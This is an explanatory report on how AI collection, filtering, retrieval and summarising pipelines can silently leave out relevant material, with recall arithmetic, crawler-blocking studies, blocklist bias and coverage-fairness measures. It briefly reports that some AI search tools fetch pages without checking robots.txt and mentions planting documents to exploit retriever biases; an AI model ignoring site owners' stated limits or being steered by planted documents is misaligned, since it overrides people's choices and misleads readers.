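# How AI filtering and summarising can leave material out unnoticed, and how to test for it

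## What an omission is and where it enters

Companies, governments and private readers increasingly use software to gather thousands of documents, reject most of them, search the rest, and write a short text that a person reads instead of the originals. Engineers call this chain of steps a pipeline. An omission is material that was in the available sources and that the reader's purpose required, but that is missing from the final text. Omissions can be accidental or deliberate, and either way the text usually looks as complete as it would with the missing material included.

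Intelligence work shows why this matters. *ai and expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses, and their sense-making, to a service that can look where they cannot. Agencies are now passing part of that job to machines. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI tools would help analysts with triage, flag trends and draft key judgments, with people still in the loop. He added that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing that report as written with no human involvement.

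### From 10,000 documents to one brief

Suppose an analyst follows one region and receives a daily brief written by AI. On a given day, 10,000 news reports, official notices, court filings and social media posts about the region are available. Twenty of them matter for her work. She needs the brief because she doesn't know which ones matter or how many there are.

First, a program collects documents from a list of feeds, websites and databases. Documents from any source not on the list never enter. Then a filter, meaning any rule or model that decides document by document what to keep, cuts the thousands collected to a few hundred. The documents it rejects form the discard pile, a term lawyers also use when they search a company's files for evidence. Tredennick explains that a legal team using such software might find 75% of the relevant documents after reviewing only 5% of the collection.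 The software saves work because the team doesn't have to review the other 95%, so nobody reads the discard pile.

Retrieval searches what the filter kept. For each question the brief should answer, a program picks the passages that seem closest to that question. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, describe the usual method, in which a model converts each passage and the question into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. The program then ranks passages by the dot product of each passage's vector with the question's, roughly a measure of how well the two line up. This is fast because the program can compute the passage vectors in advance, but a single vector has to represent everything in a passage, and the dominant themes dilute the details. A long budget report with one paragraph about a new garrison will have a vector much like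 any other budget report's.

Engineers reduce the problem by cutting documents into smaller chunks. They also often add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each of the top results and reorders them. But a reranker works only on what the search has found. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on personalised AI systems, proves this limit by noting that the reranker's selection is a subset of the search results, so it cannot contain more of the relevant items than they do.

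Finally, a language model writes the brief. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, so it can also write text. The brief is a summary, a shorter text meant to be read in place of longer ones.

Two measures describe how much gets through. Recall is the share of all relevant items that a filter or search keeps. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) defines it for a filter in a way that amounts to this, with $R$ for the set of relevant documents and $K$ for the set that the filter keeps:

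$$\text{recall} = \frac{|K \cap R|}{|R|}$$

A filter that keeps 18 of the analyst's 20 documents has a recall of 0.90. The corresponding measure for a summary is coverage, the share of the source's facts or viewpoints that the summary conveys.

Recall is hard to compute because somebody must know which documents are relevant, including those that were discarded. A reader who sees only the results can judge precision, the share of kept items that are relevant, but precision is a poor guide to recall. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recount a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident. For each of 51 requests, they stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79%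 were relevant, so they could not have told from the results that they had missed so much.

### Why a false statement is easier to catch

Researchers who study errors in AI-written text have mostly studied fabrication, usually called hallucination, in which the output contains a statement that is untrue or that the source does not support. Checking for fabrication can be slow, but the method is clear, since one compares the statement with the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a missing fact leaves no text in the output to verify, and that a summary can be fully supported by its source and still be incomplete. In one of their test cases, a speaker at a meeting said that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The defective summary says "a large share" instead, which is true but leaves out the figure.

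*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) defines hallucinations and omissions as sets of factual entities, such as names and figures. An entity is hallucinated if it appears in the output but in neither the source nor a reference summary (a model answer used for comparison). It is omitted if it appears in the reference but not in the output. Omission can't be defined against the source alone, because a summary leaves out nearly everything in its source. Testing for it therefore requires someone to have already decided what the summary should contain. In daily use there is no reference summary, because that is what the analyst asked the machine to write.

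This difficulty probably has something to do with what researchers have chosen to study. In *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026), Ehud Reiter searched the papers of two large 2025 conferences on language technology. At ACL, he found 96 papers that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, the figures were 64 and 1. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. The count is crude because it would miss papers that discuss "coverage" or "completeness" instead, and Reiter himself points to a 2004 method for checking a summary against a list of expected content. Still, the combined ratio of 160 to 1 is wide, and it can't be explained by omissions being rare. In one review of 147 AI-written medical chart summaries, cited by Lin, Welch and colleagues in *OmitEHR* (2026), clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.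 Automated reviewers can't be relied on to catch omissions either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the full instructions for one such reviewer, which told it not to flag missing information at all.

### What a summary may leave out

A summary has to leave material out, and readers want most of that material left out. Lin and colleagues estimated how much doctors omit when they summarise hospital admissions. They took 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 admissions and had a language model label whether each sentence's content appeared in the doctors' own summary. About 6% of the sentences appeared directly, another 30% or so appeared indirectly, and the remaining 63.5% did not appear. The labels agreed only moderately with clinicians' own, so these shares are approximate. Omitting that 63.5% is not in itself a failure, since much of it will be material like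 the paper's own example, a note that all other systems were reviewed and negative.

High coverage of everything is therefore a bad target. Reiter's criterion is the purpose of the text, so one checks for the key content the text needs to serve that purpose. Unimportant material can be left out, and including it may make the text less useful. (Translation is different, since it should convey the whole source.) Suppose one of the analyst's documents reports that bread prices in a provincial town have risen by a third. A brief can reasonably leave this out if her task is to track troop movements, but leaving it out is a serious omission if her task is to warn of unrest. Any test for omissions has to start with a stated purpose, because without one there is no way to tell whether the brief omits anything.

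Lin and colleagues split the detection of an omission into two judgments, whether an item belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. Deciding what belongs is harder. They train a model on old summaries to predict which sentences a clinician would have included. This is practical, but the model learns what clinicians usually include rather than what is needed, so if they have always tended to leave something out, it will learn that it is safe to leave out. Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid this question by testing only for facts that someone has already picked. Coverage can also be hard to judge. Two clinicians independently labelled the same 300 sentences as absent from a summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated, and their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

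### How small losses multiply

A document reaches the reader only if it survives every step. Write $S_1$ to $S_4$ for surviving collection, filtering, retrieval and summarising. Then

$$P(\text{reaches the reader}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\,P(S_4 \mid S_1, S_2, S_3)$$

Each factor is the chance that a document gets through a step, given that it got through all the earlier ones. With invented but not unrealistic values of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, collection brings in 19 of the analyst's 20 documents, the filter keeps about 17, retrieval finds about 14, and the summary conveys material from just under 10. The product is about 0.48, so she loses about half of what she needed even though no single step looks alarming.

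Grossman and Cormack do the same arithmetic for legal searches. If a keyword search, a machine-learning filter and a human reviewer each have a recall of 70%, the whole process has a recall of 34%. If each step has a recall of 85%, the total is 61%. Removing the keyword search then raises it to 72%, because removing a step has the same effect on recall as making it perfect. They therefore advise against running a keyword search before a machine-learning filter if cost allows.

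They also complain that courts mistake the recall of one step for the recall of the whole process. Their example is a 2013 lawsuit over hip implants made by Biomet. The company used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to about 3 million, and its expert stressed that only 0.94% of the documents without a keyword hit were relevant. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) calculated from that percentage that the keywords had missed between 86,000 and 210,000 relevant documents, compared with the 180,000 to 230,000 they had found. When the discard pile is this large, even a small percentage of it can be half of all the relevant documents. The percentage would be even lower in the analyst's case. If the filter lost ten of her twenty relevant documents, about one in a thousand documents in the discard pile would be relevant.

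The word "given" in the formula also matters, because two steps may miss the same documents. Suppose each step keeps 70% of the relevant documents in separate tests. If their failures are independent, 49% of the documents survive both steps, but if both fail on the same documents, perhaps badly scanned ones, 70% survive. The overlap raises the average share that survives, but the same documents are lost every time.

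The formula describes only a chain that runs once, in one direction. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, can rephrase a search and recover something that an earlier query missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends logging every search so that engineers can tell whether a missing item was never in the index, was there but not found, or was found but left out of the text the model worked from. Scoring each step separately is well established for fixed retrieval pipelines but less so for agents.

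### Random loss and concentrated loss

The harm from losing half of the relevant documents depends on which half is lost. Significant events tend to produce more than one report. If five documents report the same event and each has an independent 0.48 chance of getting through, the chance of losing all five is $0.52^5$, or about 4%. That chance falls further if the event goes on for several days. Random loss deprives the analyst of detail and perhaps some time. It is dangerous mainly when only one document reports something, because she will still miss it about half the time.

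Now suppose that ten of her twenty documents come from the international press and ten from local-language newspapers. Each international document gets through with probability 0.92, and each local one with probability 0.04. Average recall is still 0.48, but an event covered only by five separate local reports now has a chance of $0.96^5$, about 82%, of being missed entirely. Adding more local reports hardly helps, because the filter is just as likely to drop each of them, and if it dropped every local report, no number of them would help. The balance of the brief also shifts. On a typical day she would see nine international reports and no local ones, and might reasonably conclude that the local press had reported nothing relevant.

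Selective omission falls more heavily on one kind of source, topic or viewpoint than on others. An overall recall figure cannot reveal it, because random and selective omission can produce the same figure. Detecting it requires calculating recall separately for each kind of item. Whether omission looks random can also depend on whether one counts documents or events. If five newspapers reprint one agency story word for word, a filter will probably keep all five or drop all five, so a loss that looks random across documents can be concentrated in particular events.

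Losses of either sort have three kinds of cause: technical limits, learned bias and intent. One technical limit is that a single vector has to represent a whole document. Learned bias occurs when a model has picked up from its training material a tendency to rate some sources or subjects as less relevant than they are. Intent is involved when someone with control over a source or a step arranges for certain material to drop out. Even losses from a technical limit can follow a pattern, because the single vector mostly misses side remarks in long documents, such as the paragraph about the garrison.

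## What collection and filtering leave out

Some documents go missing from the analyst's brief before any software judges them. Her collector, the program that fetches new material each day, may not have a site's address or be able to handle its language, or the site may refuse it access. These gaps are harder to study than bad filtering because there is no rejected document to look at. Refusals are an exception because most websites publish which collectors they refuse.

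### Sites that refuse crawlers

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Most websites post a file, robots.txt, that names crawlers and lists the pages each should leave alone. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a consent and payment system for AI agents, stresses that this file only states a preference. Nothing on the server enforces it, so a crawler that ignores it still gets the page. To block crawlers, a site owner has to set the server to refuse them, usually by the name a crawler gives when it connects.

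News sites and popular sites, which the analyst would least like to miss, are more likely than others to restrict AI crawlers. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, in August and September 2025. Only 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer a user's question and so is closer to what her collector does. Above 14% of news and politics sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) reports that about 25% of the top thousand sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million.

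Credible news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 4,079 sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check had graded as either highly credible or unreliable. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler completely, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A crawler that follows these rules may therefore collect too little credible news relative to misinformation.

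But these files record only what sites ask for. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them, so there was almost no gap on that measure. Under a second Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The ratings also concentrate on English-language outlets, so the study provides little evidence about the local press in the analyst's region.

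A publisher that tries to block AI companies may disappear from one AI tool's answers but still appear in another's. In a small test for *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 randomly generated news queries to four AI products. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, never appeared as a source in ChatGPT or Gemini. It did appear in 36% of Perplexity's answers and in 52.5% of the 61 AI Overviews that Google showed above its search results. The source ChatGPT used most was the Guardian, which has licensed its content to AI companies and appeared in 58% of answers. Someone reading only ChatGPT would see respectable sources and have no reason to notice that Britain's most popular news outlet was missing.

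Two marketing companies have published counts that seem to conflict. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* found that 70.6% of the leading news sites that block ChatGPT-User still appeared in its AI citation data. That figure includes any site that appeared at all, and doesn't show how often the sites would have appeared without the block. ElBermawy (2026), in *The New Readers*, analysed 31 million citations from 11 AI products and concluded that blocking works, but only against companies that honour it. Grok, AI Overviews and DeepSeek produced roughly half of the news citations in that sample and gave publishers no working way to opt out.

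The BBC's absence from ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated view that robots.txt rules may not apply when a person has asked for the page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, ran test websites and watched which AI search tools requested robots.txt before fetching a page. Anthropic's did, but they saw no such request from OpenAI's or xAI's. They gave each tool an address to open, whereas a news query requires the tool to find the BBC in a search index first, and the BBC may be missing because a different crawler builds that index. The BBC's servers may also block OpenAI's requests.

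Blocking crawlers can come too late for pages that a company has already stored. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that many chatbots kept returning content from test websites after researchers took the sites offline or added a robots.txt file that barred every crawler. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. Copies on other sites have a similar effect. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles.

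Copies also explain why paywalls seem to remove less than one might expect. In its 2026 audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found that AI models readily covered stories from paywalled Canadian outlets, in most cases because a competitor had published a free version. But an exclusive investigation or a specialist newsletter has no free equivalent, so a collector that respects paywalls will miss it. *When Search Eats the Web* cites evidence that blocking has a similar effect. When major publishers opt out, AI search engines keep their general knowledge but get worse in specialised domains.

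Language filters are a cruder barrier. The best-documented case is C4, a large collection of web text that Google's researchers built from an April 2019 crawl to train language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that C4's builders kept only pages that a language detector classified as English with a probability of at least 0.99. A threshold that strict probably also removes some pages that mix English with another language. The remaining pages came overwhelmingly from a few countries. Pakistan and Nigeria have two of the world's largest English-speaking populations, but for every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, C4 had about six hosted in Pakistan and three in Nigeria. Hosting is a rough guide to authorship, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia. If the analyst's collector had a filter like this, it would remove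 her ten local-language documents during collection, and improving the later steps wouldn't bring them back.

### Pages and files that arrive incomplete

A collector can also fetch a document but lose part of it. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested this by putting unguessable codes in their web pages and asking search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to repeat them. The server's log showed whether a tool had fetched the page, and the codes in its answer showed how much of the page the language model had received.

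All three tools fetched files in all eight formats tested, but OpenAI's then rejected four of them: Markdown, XML, CSV and Word's DOCX. It used only the label that a server attaches to a file. It could read a 2 KB text when the server labelled it as HTML, but reported the same text as "unsupported" when it was labelled as CSV, a common format for tables. On public websites, the tool rejected 98% of XML files. If a ministry publishes its contracts as CSV files, a collector built on this tool would download them but reject them all.

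Other losses were harder to notice. Many pages load their main text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and none of the three tools returned codes loaded this way. They also missed text inside script blocks. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked use these blocks to hold a machine-readable description of the page. xAI's tool downloaded long pages in full but returned codes only from the first half megabyte, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's returned every code on pages of up to 2 MB. The median homepage the researchers measured was 158 KB, so xAI's cut-off would rarely affect ordinary news pages. It would affect a court judgment or budget posted as one long page with the annexes at the end.

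A single failure can also have lasting effects. The researchers made new pages return an error, repaired them and asked the tools about them again. Anthropic's tool never retried during the tests, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI's tool started fetching the repaired pages after about 25 minutes, but in 70% of those trials its answer still quoted the old error. This would presumably affect small newspapers with unreliable servers most, and they may be the only outlets covering a provincial town.

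AI tools can also miss parts of files that people upload directly, and developers publish some of these limits. Lojo's *AI Document Summaries* describes those in Google's documentation for the Gemini API, which lets other software use Google's models. The API reads only the first sheet of a spreadsheet, and it takes the cell values from Excel files without formulas or formatting. It shows the model PDF pages as images but takes only text and embedded images from DOCX and PPTX files, so charts and layout that are kept in a PDF may be lost when the same report is uploaded as a Word file. According to its help page, Google's notebook research tool doesn't import footnotes or comments from Google files. If a budget total excludes the border districts and only a footnote mentions this, an analyst using the tool will get the total without that warning.

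Software extracts the text from scanned pages, and Lojo advises checking names, dates, decimal points and minus signs in its output against the original. If the software misreads a person's name, a later search for that name won't match the misread version, and the page can be missed.

### Relevance filters and rare documents

Most filters give each collected document $d$ a score $s(d)$ for how relevant it appears, and keep it if the score reaches a threshold $t$. Raising $t$ lets fewer irrelevant documents through (false alarms), but it also discards more relevant ones. A filter can avoid both kinds of error only if it scores every relevant document above every irrelevant one.

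The usual way to grade such decisions is accuracy, the share of documents that the filter handles correctly. It works badly when relevant documents are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 documents are relevant, and compare four settings (the results are invented):

| Setting | Relevant documents kept | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.8% |
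| High threshold | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 33% | 99.7% |
| Medium threshold | 18 | 400 | 0.90 | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| Low threshold | 20 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.7% | 70.0% |

The filter that rejects everything has the best accuracy and zero recall. It makes only 20 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, but those mistakes are the only 20 documents the analyst wanted. Accuracy weights missed documents and false alarms equally, and there are 499 irrelevant documents for each relevant one, so false alarms dominate the total. An engineer who adjusts the filter to maximise accuracy will end up close to the top row. Most analysts would probably choose the third setting, even though about 96% of what it keeps is irrelevant.

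If the score is a reliable probability $p$ that the document is relevant, one can work out where the threshold should be. Let $c_m$ be the cost of missing a relevant document and $c_f$ the cost of reading an irrelevant one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$, and discarding it has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$. Keeping it is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If missing a relevant document is as bad as reading 100 irrelevant ones, the threshold should be 1/101, or about 0.01. A common default of 0.5 makes sense only if missing a relevant document is as bad as reading one irrelevant one. Both thresholds assume that the scores are accurate probabilities of relevance, and checking this for rare documents involves sampling the ones the filter discarded.

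A single threshold can also produce the concentrated loss described earlier. A filter trained mostly on international journalism may give all local reports slightly lower scores. A threshold that removes only a few international reports can then remove most of the local ones, even if nobody wrote a rule about local newspapers.

### Word blocklists

Some filters use a blocklist instead of a score, rejecting any document that contains a word on the list. C4's builders used a list of sexual and offensive words that was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this step to see exactly what the list had removed.

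The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the model's creators call Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Much of what it removed was material it wasn't meant to catch. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, only 31% of the pages fell into the largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

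The dialect figures need some care because the model learned from tweets and US census data and may misjudge ordinary web pages. The 42% removal rate also doesn't show how many of the removed pages the builders would have wanted to keep. The researchers read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. So the list was often right about individual pages, but it still made many mistakes, and they were unevenly distributed.

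The list also seems to be biased against long documents. According to the published totals, it removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so the average removed page was over three times as long as the average page that stayed. This is probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. A blocklist in the analyst's pipeline could likewise remove a 200-page human rights report because its only quotation from a victim's testimony contains a listed word.

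Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build collections of web text, but at least one later project still used one, listing web addresses instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection with an adult-content filter based on about 3.7 million listed web addresses and domains. With this kind of list, a medical article isn't removed for containing one bad word. However, the list includes several social networks where users can post adult material, so everything else on those networks could also be filtered out. Whether this treats minority writers better or worse than a word list is an open question. Answering it would require comparing the collection with an unfiltered copy, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4.

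### Top-k retrieval and its limits

Retrieval has no fixed standard of relevance either. The program ranks the passages by comparing vectors, called embeddings, and passes on the top $k$, say 10. It passes on 10 even if none of them is relevant. If 20 passages are relevant, it still passes on only 10, so recall can't exceed 0.5 however good the ranking is. A larger $k$ gives the later steps more text to process, so engineers have a reason to keep $k$ small.

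Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether a question could always be found that would bring up any given set of $k$ documents. They proved that it can't if the embeddings have too few dimensions, meaning too few numbers in each vector. Suppose there are $n$ documents, every embedding has length 1, and the documents in the desired set must each beat all the others by a score gap of at least $2\gamma$. Then every possible set of $k$ documents can be retrieved only if the number of dimensions $d$ satisfies

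$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of $k$ documents. The proof is a packing argument. Two questions that retrieve different sets must have embeddings at least $2\gamma$ apart, so one can draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around each question without any two overlapping. All these balls have to fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$, which has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them. The number of possible sets grows very quickly with $n$ and $k$, and at some point there isn't enough room.

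This bound isn't very alarming for the analyst. With 10,000 documents, $k = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it requires 233 dimensions, and the embedding models that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096. With a million documents and $k = 1{,}000$, it requires 3,296, but most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000. Even then, she needs only the sets that answer her questions, not every possible set.

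The experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short invented profiles, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Each question has exactly two correct profiles, and the researchers chose these to cover nearly every possible pair from a set of 46 people. The best embedding models struggled to reach 20% recall even with $k = 100$. When the collection held only those 46 people's profiles, none of these models found every correct profile even with $k = 20$, so a model could return nearly half the collection and still miss a correct one.

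The theorem can't explain that second result. The researchers showed that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-profile version if an optimisation program fits the vectors directly to the correct answers, and the real models had many times more. So current models fall well short of what their dimensions allow. Training a model on similar questions barely helped, which suggests that unfamiliar material wasn't the cause. LIMIT is an artificial test, with combinations chosen to be difficult, and Weller and colleagues note that they can't predict which kinds of real combination will fail. An unusual request that links otherwise unrelated documents seems the most likely to fail, such as a request for everything about either fuel contracts or school closures near the border.

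Older keyword search did much better on LIMIT. BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the words they share with the question, came close to a perfect score. But when the researchers replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with about 39% for one of the embedding models. Using keyword and embedding search together would probably miss less than using either alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles at once and asked to pick out the right ones, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. That approach is too slow for the first search through a large collection, so it could only be used to rerank the results of that search.

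Embedding models also score documents higher for features that have nothing to do with relevance. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, wrote 250 questions about facts in Wikipedia articles, each with one sentence that contained the answer. For each question they made pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared the scores. The models gave higher scores when the answer sentence came at the beginning than when it came further down, and when it stood alone than when the rest of the article followed it. Documents also scored higher if they repeated the name in the question or spelled it the same way. For a question about "Seyhun", a page with that spelling scored higher than one with "Houshang Seyhoun", although both were about the same architect.

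The researchers then combined several of these biases. One document repeated the name in the question and added a sentence about that person or thing, but didn't contain the answer. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Six standard embedding models preferred the document with the answer in between 0.4% and 2.4% of cases, and the two more advanced retrievers tested managed 7.6% and 8.0%. A coin toss would have scored 50%. This is a worst case that the researchers designed to be one, and most of the models were already a few years old. Cutting documents into small chunks should also help. (Someone who knows these preferences can also plant documents that exploit them.)

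Even so, the losing document looks a lot like the budget report with a paragraph about a new garrison. The preference for matching spellings also causes problems for an analyst working across languages. Local and international newspapers often spell the same foreign name differently in Latin letters, so if she uses the international spelling in her questions, the search is less likely to return the local reports.

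### Which losses leave a log entry

A program can log only what it has received and treated as a separate item. This mostly determines which of these losses somebody could later find:

| Loss | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Site missing from the collection list | No entry |
| Site refuses the crawler | An entry, if the collector records refusals |
| File type the tool won't read | An error message, as with OpenAI's tool |
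| JavaScript text, or text beyond a size limit | No entry, since the fetch counts as a success |
| Later spreadsheet sheets, footnotes, comments | Often only a general limit in the developer's documentation |
| Document below the filter's threshold | Its score, if engineers keep the discard pile |
| Document with a blocklisted word | The rejection and the word, if engineers record them |
| Passage outside the top $k$ | Its rank, if engineers save more of the ranking than they pass on |

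Several rows contain an "if", and that condition may not be met. Storing the scores of 9,600 rejected documents a day costs little, but a pipeline doesn't need them to produce its brief, so engineers may not store them unless somebody asks.

Log entries can also mislead. Chen and colleagues found that Google's tool returned the same general error for every file it refused, without giving a cause. They also changed pages after OpenAI's tool had read them and waited until the server's log showed the tool had fetched the new version. About 60% of the follow-up answers still described the old version.

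## What summaries leave out

By the time a language model writes the analyst's brief, the earlier steps have cut 10,000 documents to perhaps a few dozen passages. She may give the model a topic and a length, but she can't list the facts to include because she doesn't know them yet. The model therefore selects the content, and the brief can leave out what she needed even if collection, filtering and retrieval worked perfectly.

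### How a model selects content

A language model learns what belongs in a summary from the many human-written abstracts and summaries in its training text, not from rules someone has written. Developers then usually tune it on people's ratings of its answers, so that it produces more of what the raters liked. A rater can see at a glance whether a summary is clear and confident, but has to read the source carefully to see what is missing. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, suggest that raters may mark down answers that are hedged or very precise, which would teach a model to leave the hedges out. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

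The length limit then forces out most of the source. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) tested summaries of court cases that average 4,382 words. The human summaries of those cases average 273 words, about 6% of the original length.

Summaries are more likely to keep points that the source repeats. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues note in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) that many summarising systems favour majority views because they rely on how often something appears. Frequency is a reasonable clue to importance when the sources are independent. But if five newspapers reprint one agency story and a local reporter contradicts it, the count is five to one even though there are only two independent accounts.

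Where an article appears in the input also affects how well a summary covers it. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four models sets of ten articles about the same news event and checked which articles' facts appeared in the summaries. GPT-4o covered the articles at the start of its input best, and Llama 3.1 those at the end. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet covered those in the middle slightly less well. So the order in which the retrieval program lists the analyst's passages can affect what she reads, and switching to another model may only change which passages are covered less well.

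A summarising model chooses the content and writes the text in a single pass, so it produces no score or rank for the points it leaves out. This makes its omissions harder to trace than a filter's.

### Minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests whether AI summaries of public consultations represent unusual opinions as well as common ones. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated an AI summary on the same question, including how well it represented their opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how the writer of a given opinion would score a given summary. The study's results for minority opinions are this model's predictions, not ratings by people who hold those opinions.

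For the minority test, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI is changing people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, then had the AI models summarise all 1,000 opinions on a question at once. With every model, the people who answered yes got lower representation scores than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst of 18 models were only 0.07 apart on the study's overall quality score.

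People can be wrong in thinking their opinion is unusual. One of these participants had written only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, which many others also thought. So the researchers also used embeddings to pick out opinions that were unlike others with the same stance or topic. For example, one participant said that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another used AI to ferment kombucha. With most models, these opinions also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the difference. The two methods picked out largely different people, with less than 10% overlap.

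How far these gaps can be trusted depends on the scoring model. Its scores correlate only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. It may also have learned that people who write vague or odd opinions tend to give low ratings, in which case it would score them low whatever the summary said. Leaving out the kombucha isn't a failure if the reader is setting AI policy. The tariff result is more worrying, because officials who consult the public on trade presumably want to know who disagrees and why.

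### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

Detecting selective omission in summaries requires a measure of how evenly a summary treats different groups of sources. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, use two such measures from a 2024 paper: Equal Coverage, for a single summary, and Coverage Parity, for a collection of summaries. Both require someone to label each document by group, such as positive or negative reviews.

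The calculation starts with an entailment model, a program that estimates whether one text implies another. For each document $d_i$ and each sentence of the summary $S$, it estimates the probability that some part of the document supports the sentence. Averaging over the summary's sentences gives the document's coverage, $p(d_i, S)$. Subtracting the average coverage of all the documents in the set, $\bar{p}(S)$, shows whether this document did better or worse than the rest:

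$$c(d_i, S) = p(d_i, S) - \bar{p}(S)$$

Equal Coverage averages these differences within each of the $K$ groups, drops the minus signs and takes the mean over the groups:

$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\text{mean of } c(d_i, S) \text{ over the documents in group } k\,\right|$$

Coverage Parity uses the same formula, but takes each group's mean over the source documents for all the summaries in the collection. On both measures, zero means coverage is perfectly even, and higher scores are worse.

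Suppose a government in the analyst's region closes a border crossing. On Monday she has eight documents about it, six in favour and two against. Each document in favour has a coverage of 0.50 and each one against has 0.10. The average is 0.40, so the groups differ from it by +0.10 and −0.30, and Equal Coverage is (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. On Tuesday the documents split the same way, but the brief leans towards those against, with a coverage of 0.30 for each document in favour and 0.70 for each one against. The average is still 0.40, the differences are −0.10 and +0.30, and Equal Coverage is again 0.20.

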